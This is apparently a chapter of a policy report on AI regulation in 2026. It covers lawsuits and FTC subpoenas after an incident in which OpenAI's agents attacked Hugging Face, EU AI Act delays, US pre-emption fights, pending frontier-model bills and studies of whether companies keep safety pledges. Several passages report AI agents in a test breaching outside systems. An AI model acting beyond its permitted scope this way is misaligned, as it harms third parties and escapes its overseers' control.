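American authorities have relied on laws that were not written for AI. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. A legal nonprofit had already sued in San Francisco, arguing that the attack broke the state's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's reply that the nonprofit's suit is completely without merit. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight other attorneys general sued OpenAI in October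 under consumer protection law, but a headline in The News International says that case is about young people's safety and mental health.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken the strongest federal action. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). A subpoena is a legal demand for documents, so it binds the companies, unlike the White House accord. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes more than 50 pages of questions for each company about past incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under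 oath.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the agents hack someone. In America, that would make developers liable whether or not the model was on sale, a distinction European lawyers are still arguing about. But the FTC can act only against unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers. Because Hugging Face is a business and the Medicare portal belongs to a foreign government, the FTC would probably have to show that a company exposed consumers' data or misled them about its safety, as it has done against firms with poor data security. The FTC has not said it has found any violation.

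Its subpoenas also went out about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. An investigation can reveal more than a short incident report would, but it comes too late to warn others whose systems the same agent might enter. A report filed within days could warn them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to carry out SB 53, says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort it. If the reporting threshold were low enough to cover every odd thing an agent does in a test, officials could miss the important reports among the trivial ones.

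Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI, which had opposed the 2024 bill, asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That describes the attack on Hugging Face well and is a more useful threshold than deaths or a billion dollars of damage. However, the passage on monitoring does not mention reporting. Unless the legislature also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, Fernhill would have to look for such break-ins but would not have to report the ones it found.

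## Changing the rules: delays, repeals and pending bills

To adopt OpenAI's proposal, California would have to amend a law that took effect only in January 2026. Other governments have already changed their AI rules this quickly, or abandoned them. The EU postponed duties it had passed in 2024, Colorado postponed and then rewrote a law from the same year, and Canada's bill died in committee.

### The EU's 2026 amendment

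The European Commission proposed the first substantive amendment to the AI Act on 19 November 2025. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and some of the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. As Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing, the Commission wanted to confirm that standards or other tools were ready before the duties took effect. The duties would have applied six months after that confirmation for uses such as hiring and twelve months after it for AI in products, with a final date for each in case the standards never came.

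The Parliament's committees rejected this in March 2026 because companies would not have known when to be ready, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*. The committees wanted fixed dates and got them in a deal with member states on 7 May. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline of 2 August. Companies had known the likely outcome since May, but the old deadline remained law until the regulation took effect.

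| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes, where companies try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

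The amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained its power to enforce them in August as planned. The rules on telling people they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake also started on time. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause.

#### New bans and new powers

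Two bans took effect on 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that produce realistic nude or sexual material of identifiable people without their consent, and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. If Fernhill, the invented developer, sells a general image generator, it breaks these bans only if such output is foreseeable and repeatable and Fernhill lacks reasonable safeguards. A business using the generator breaks them only if it sets out to make such material.

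According to *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe had complained that earlier drafts did not explain how good the safeguards must be. The final text partly addresses their concerns by requiring safeguards to match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the chance of misuse. The researchers also worried that checking consent could itself invade people's privacy, which remains a problem.

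The amendment also made the AI Office responsible for supervising most AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and make its promises legally binding. According to National Law Review, the office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues. With an annual turnover of €50 billion, Fernhill would pay up to about €6.8 million a day.

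Lawmakers rejected the Commission's proposal to stop requiring companies to register listed systems that they had judged to be low-risk. Consumer groups, doctors and the EU's data protection authorities had objected, and the final law kept the requirement with a shorter form. But lawmakers did weaken the duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they do not have to ensure any particular level of it.

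#### Why the Commission wanted a delay

The Commission argued that complying without standards would cost companies more than it had expected when it proposed the Act. It estimated that its amendments could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. It attributed more than half of that to the change to staff training, and between €68 million and €204 million to the later dates.

The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the changes were technical. That reason is hard to accept when the changes delay protections for job applicants by 16 months. Soares cites two campaign groups' finding that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations.

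The missing standards still justified some delay, since only one of the main ones was ready by October 2026. Companies could have complied without them, but small firms in particular would have had to guess what an inspector would accept. The European Commission said in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the new timetable would help ensure that standards were in place first. Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements are too heavy, replies that the EU only gave itself more time. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between enforcing the duties without them and postponing a second time.

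#### Systems that may never have to comply

Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The 2024 version contained the same exemption, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring tool sold before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". The exemption also covers later sales of the same version, so if Fernhill sells a single copy of its CV sorter in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to other employers for years without doing the bias checks. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this a loophole that encourages companies to rush their riskiest systems to market. The EU's data protection authorities had also advised against giving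 companies a long period to sell high-risk systems before the rules applied, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

The exemption has limits. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change. The Act's bans apply to every system, as do older laws on discrimination and data protection. Software also rarely stays the same for long, and if Fernhill rebuilt the CV sorter on a newer model, it would probably lose the exemption. But this could discourage Fernhill from redesigning a tool it knows is biased, because the redesign would trigger all the duties it had avoided.

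### The American fight over state laws

In the United States, the main dispute has been over pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. A consumer group counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

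Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with her colleague Ted Cruz and then abandoned it. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* describes how she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing the moratorium altogether. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Blackburn and many others had objected to a ban on state rules with too little federal protection to replace them, not necessarily to pre-emption itself. In March 2026 she published her own bill, which aimed to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*.

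Republicans next tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the most objectionable ones, and agencies to consider withholding some federal grants from states that kept them.

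The larger states kept legislating despite the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following July. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that pre-emption would still need a deal between the parties in Congress, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

#### Colorado

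The order may have had more effect in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act was the first broad state law on high-risk systems. The act required companies that make or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes, so in August 2025 they delayed the start to 30 June 2026.

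In his December order, Trump singled out the act, claiming that it might force AI models to give false answers. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The next month legislators replaced it with a narrower act that takes effect in January 2027. The new act relies mainly on telling people when software helps make an important decision about them, explaining unfavourable results and giving them a chance for human review.

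The general duty to guard against bias no longer applies to Fernhill's CV sorter, though ordinary discrimination law still does. The governor and many businesses had wanted a narrower law since 2024, so federal pressure was probably not the only cause of the change.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

A federal *floor* sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal *ceiling* prevents them from going further. If Fernhill discovers a critical safety incident that does not put lives in immediate danger, New York's law will give it 72 hours to report. The Great American AI Act, the bipartisan draft of June 2026, would have given it 15 days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Fernhill would still have to meet New York's deadline if the federal one were a floor, but would have 15 days everywhere if it were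 a ceiling.

A federal ceiling can be higher than a state's own requirements. The same draft would have required two audits a year of large developers, whereas Illinois will require one. The objection is that if Congress set the ceiling too low, states could not correct the mistake, and Congress rarely returns to a subject quickly.

The draft bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would override state laws on AI development for three years. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that this "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

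When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act in July, they limited pre-emption to the catastrophic risks the bill covered. This won over one consumer group, Public Knowledge, according to Rep. Trahan's office. It did not satisfy the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees had no way to report violations. In September the group and dozens of others wrote to Senate leaders asking for a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed.

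Trahan has since rewritten the bill to override only state laws that are less strict, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, citing Politico. The new version also adds audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not formally backed it. The change protects state laws but removes much of what companies and many Republicans wanted from a federal bill, a single set of rules.

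### Pending bills and the new Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What a developer needs before release | Sponsors |
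|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as rewritten | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards to meet | Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval | Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Compliance with safety standards set by government | Two Democrats, one Republican |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in July 2027, those parts would apply from January 2029. The government's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

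Several other proposals overlap with these:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026, would make developers keep the ability to shut their models down. The Homeland Security Department could order them to use it, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).
- Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. It would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
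- The American AI Security Act followed on 18 September. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, contrasts its mandatory requirements with the voluntary testing in Trump's June order.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a December floor vote on a package of AI bills. He called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

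#### After the November elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and will take control in January. Voters seem to want action. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), though some may have been thinking more about electricity bills than about frontier models.

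The Democrats can pass a bill through the House alone, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so they would need four Republicans there. Trump could then veto it. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House (31 more than the Democrats have) and 67 in the Senate (11 more). Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry down (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

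A law that Trump is willing to sign is therefore more likely than one that passes over his veto. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. Trump's September accord asks companies to hire outside auditors, so he would find it harder to oppose a bill requiring those audits than to oppose the MONITOR Act's licences. He would probably ask for pre-emption in return, and the Democrats would have to decide how much state law to give up.

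### Bills that never became law

#### Britain

The British government promised more than two years ago to regulate the most powerful models but has not produced a bill. The King's Speech of July 2024 referred to "appropriate legislation" but did not list an AI bill. Ministers have not published a draft since, so developers cannot prepare for the law and MPs cannot suggest improvements. If the next King's Speech comes in late 2027, a bill announced in it would be unlikely to pass before 2028.

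Members of Parliament who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills, and campaigners have hoped for one on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These bills are unlikely to become law. The Commons debates them on only a few Fridays each session, and opponents can often stop one at its second reading, the first full debate, by talking until time runs out. Even a popular bill usually needs ministers to find time for it. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, got a bill for a new AI authority through all its stages in the House of Lords in May 2024. It lapsed within weeks because of the general election, and he had to reintroduce it in 2025.

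Private members' bills can still put pressure on ministers, who have to explain in public why they oppose them, but they don't bind companies until they pass.

#### Canada

Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022 but combined it with a reform of privacy law, so disagreements over either part held up both. Critics complained that officials had not consulted the public before writing the AI part and had left its most important term, "high-impact", undefined. In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed long amendments to fill such gaps, including duties for general-purpose systems. A House of Commons committee was still working through the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament suspended, which ended the bill along with all other unfinished government bills.

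No general AI law has replaced Canada's old bill. Mark Carney's government appointed an AI minister, Evan Solomon, who put more emphasis on getting businesses to use AI and said he would not bring the old bill back in full. Companies can still follow a voluntary code for generative AI from 2023. Neither of the two pending bills, on privacy and online safety, would require Fernhill to test a frontier model. The previous government might have passed an AI law before Justin Trudeau resigned if it had put AI in a separate bill and settled the main definitions at the start.

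### How easily each kind of rule can be undone

| Kind of rule | Who can undo it | Example | Notice to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | The Commission proposes; the Parliament and member states must agree | High-risk duties postponed in 2026 | Eight months from the proposal, but six days between the final law and the old deadline |
| US state law | Legislature and governor | Colorado's act replaced in 2026 | About seven months before the new version starts |
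| Executive order | The president alone | Biden's 2023 order revoked in 2025 | None |
| Promise of a law | Ministers, by doing nothing | Britain's AI bill | None |

Statutes are the hardest rules to undo because several bodies have to agree, usually in public. The EU kept its registration requirement partly because objectors had months to argue against removing it. A president can change policy by executive order without giving objectors that chance, and ministers can drop a promise without announcing it. Australia reversed its position in December 2025 and again in July 2026, which left companies unsure whether to prepare for mandatory rules.

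A law is easiest to weaken between the day it passes and the day it applies. The EU and Colorado both softened duties that had not started, while the EU left its existing bans and its duties on general-purpose models in place. Before the start date, companies can still save money by getting a law changed, and few members of the public have used the protections they would lose. Companies that prepared early for August 2026 also spent money that their slower competitors did not. Some companies may now expect another delay and put off preparing for December 2027.

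Governments can also tighten rules quickly if an existing statute lets them. In June 2026, according to Mills, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Export law already allowed such letters, so Congress did not have to pass a new law. Acting quickly was useful if the models were as dangerous as officials feared, but other developers had little way of knowing whether they would receive similar letters.

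The EU's method is slower. When the Commission changes the computing threshold for systemic risk, the Parliament and member states normally have three months to block the change. Fernhill would get at least that much warning before a new threshold applied to its next model.

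## Judging whether the rules change what companies do

Even a rule that nobody repeals or postpones may make no difference to companies. They can ignore it, comply only on paper, or already be doing what it asks. A government can judge its rules by five things, shown here for Fernhill, the invented developer:

- promises kept: Fernhill said outsiders could test its next model, and it lets them;
- duties met: the law requires a summary of its training data, and Fernhill publishes one;
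- risks found and fixed: a test shows that the model gives useful help with a pathogen, and Fernhill repairs the safeguards before release;
- harm avoided: an attack that would have happened doesn't;
- cost: the money and time all this takes, and any useful products that people have to do without.

Promises and duties are the easiest to check because they usually leave documents. Avoided harm matters most and is the hardest to measure.

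### Why avoided harm is hard to measure

Researchers cannot judge AI rules by comparing companies subject to them with similar companies that are not, because about a dozen companies build most frontier models and sell them around the world. If the EU makes one of these companies improve its safeguards, the company will probably use the same safeguards in Canada. A good safety record in Canada would then be little evidence that Canadian rules work.

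Legislators also tend to write existing practice into law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest proposals failed and the more modest ones that passed mirror what the industry was already doing. Every developer could comply with such a law without changing anything, although the law might still stop them from weakening their current practices.

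Catastrophes are too rare to count. Suppose the chance of one is 1% a year without rules and 0.5% with them. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then:

without rules: 0.99^10 ≈ 90%

with rules: 0.995^10 ≈ 95%

Ten quiet years would be almost no evidence that the rules worked, even if they had halved the risk.

Smaller incidents are more common, but the number on record depends on who reports them. A country that introduces a good reporting duty will probably record more incidents. Researchers have therefore mostly studied promises and documents.

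### Have companies kept their promises?

#### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

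The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. They did much worse on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government.

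A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that protects its models well but has good reason not to explain how could still score zero. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but many companies passed because they made no models that generate either.

The study can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74% and the other companies averaged 41%, but the members may already have been more careful before they made the commitments.

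#### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined them later. Eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The research group SaferAI graded the twelve existing frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The median score was 18%, with Anthropic at 34%, OpenAI at 33% and Cohere at 8%. Low scores are unsurprising, because industries like aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a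 great deal by copying one another.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Seven scored zero on internal audit. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring.

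Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, so a company that makes detailed promises and breaks them could still score well. They give xAI as an example of poor follow-through. It had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the document that normally contains them. xAI also included specific danger thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

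#### The two indexes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The experts drew on public documents, benchmark results and companies' survey answers available up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

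The overall grades depend heavily on the panel, because each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. A more solid finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger line. Anyone can check this by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. A pledge to pause is of little use if the company can withdraw it when its models approach that line. Some of the four now say that whether they pause depends on what their competitors do.

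*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford University, measures how much developers disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder and scored some companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. Meta, which had been scored before, dropped from 60 to 31. Adding new companies can't explain that drop, though the harder indicators might explain some of it.

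### Have legal duties made a difference?

#### Safety frameworks

The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies, including xAI and Meta, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. The timing suggests that legislation led companies to write more, but four of the five had weakened their promises to pause.

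In December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework separate from its older voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. California can fine a large developer for departing from the framework it publishes under the law, but probably not for dropping a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. Anyone judging SB 53 therefore needs to check which document contains the promise.

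Outsiders can't see some of the most useful evidence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers' periodic reports under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice are private. The public therefore can't tell whether a company is telling regulators much more than it publishes.

#### Training summaries

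The EU's requirement that companies publish a summary of their training data offers better evidence, because it applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce it. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has been searching for these summaries since before enforcement began.

| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | No count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
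| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, report that none of the major developers had published a summary of their training content by January 2026, five months after the duty to do so took effect. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) shows that many had done so by the week fines became possible.

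MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary at that point. Later in August, the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* also listed summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The Commission has not named the companies it wrote to, so outsiders can't be sure that the requests led to these summaries. The lab may also have become better at finding summaries, and developers released more models that needed one. But several large companies that had published no summaries while there was no penalty began publishing them around the time enforcement began. This is the clearest sign so far that enforcing an AI rule changes what companies do.

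The published summaries were often not very informative. The lab gave most summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In August it found that no company had listed the websites it took text from, although the official template calls for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. The best grades went to small developers such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which suggests that OpenAI has the resources to write a good summary too.

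The lab favours more disclosure, and it may grade usefulness more strictly than a court would. Its count of missing summaries may be too high, because one summary can sometimes cover several closely related models. It may also be too low, because it includes no Chinese models, and Alibaba and Moonshot AI don't appear among the companies that have published.

The European Commission says models on the market before 2 August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027. Researchers could therefore make a fairer comparison by looking at models the same company released shortly before and after 2 August 2025, which would help separate the effect of the law from differences between companies.

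#### Smaller developers

Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked, hosts millions of models, datasets and applications, many by individuals and small teams. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than four million of the pages that describe them and found that only 1,394, or 0.033%, made a relevant mention of the AI Act. Most of these mentions were short statements that the owner complied or that users were responsible for complying, and they gave little detail about how. One owner cited the Act to claim an exemption for a model below 10^23 FLOP, but that figure appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

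A developer can leave the Act unmentioned without breaching it, since open-source developers are exempt from some duties and others may comply without naming the law. Still, the study suggests that many small developers either don't know whether the Act applies to them or don't think it worth mentioning.

In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 automated online tools that claim to assess compliance and warned that relying on them may create a false sense of compliance.

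### What the rules cost

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the law would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of the system's value. Officials were making the case for the law at the time, and they had to guess what technical standards that had not yet been written would require. The figure also covers only the supplier's costs, so an employer that buys Fernhill's CV sorter would have to pay separately for someone to oversee it.

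American opponents of state AI laws use a much larger number. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding those laws would save the US federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, expects that revenue because companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance.

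This depends on two assumptions: that state laws slow adoption considerably, and that faster adoption would make the economy, and so tax revenue, grow. Suppose pre-emption had only half the effect on tax revenue that Wagener assumes. The saving would then be:

$39 billion + ($561 billion ÷ 2) ≈ $320 billion

The estimate would be $39 billion if tax revenue were unaffected. It comes from CCIA, whose members would benefit from pre-emption, rather than from an independent economist. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone, so the total doesn't isolate the cost of SB 53.

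Neither figure subtracts the value of any harm the rules prevent. A low cost is not necessarily a good sign, because a rule that costs companies nothing may not have changed what they do. Once a duty has applied for a year, regulators could collect better evidence by asking companies what they spent to comply with it.

### How to judge a country's rules

The questions below go from easiest to hardest to answer. If any of the first four has no good answer, the rule probably has little effect.

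| Question | Documents that answer it | Signs that the rule exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| What must companies do, and from when? | The law and its amendments, or the signed text of a promise | Important terms have no definition, or the start date keeps moving |
| Who checks, and what can they do about a breach? | The regulator's legal powers, budget and staffing figures | Nobody has the job, or the largest fine is less than the cost of complying |
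| What have companies produced? | Safety frameworks, training summaries, audit reports | Phrases such as "may use", blank fields, or documents that are very hard to find |
| What has the regulator done about poor work? | Information requests, orders, court filings, annual reports | Outsiders have published the gaps and the regulator has not acted |
| Has a company changed its conduct? | Old and new versions of its framework, incident reports, government test results | The company relaxes a limit when its models get close to it |
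| What did compliance cost? | Companies' actual spending, official reviews | Companies report no extra work at all |

Large fines are a poor measure of whether a regulator is acting. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, expects the EU to issue more orders to correct problems than major fines in its first year of enforcement. He told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

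The White House accord of September 2026 already does badly on the second question, because no federal agency is responsible for checking whether companies keep to it. The EU's rule that companies must publish summaries of their training data does better. It has a clear start date, the AI Office can impose fines and has asked companies for missing summaries, and many companies have now published one. Nobody has yet shown that the rule has changed which data companies use.

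Another test is whether the people a rule should protect can complain when a company breaks it. The EU's public complaints tool does not cover the duties on model providers. Businesses that build on a model have their own channel for complaints about its provider, and insiders can report a problem anonymously. A novelist who can't find Fernhill's training summary can't use any of these channels, even though one purpose of the summary is to help authors enforce their rights.
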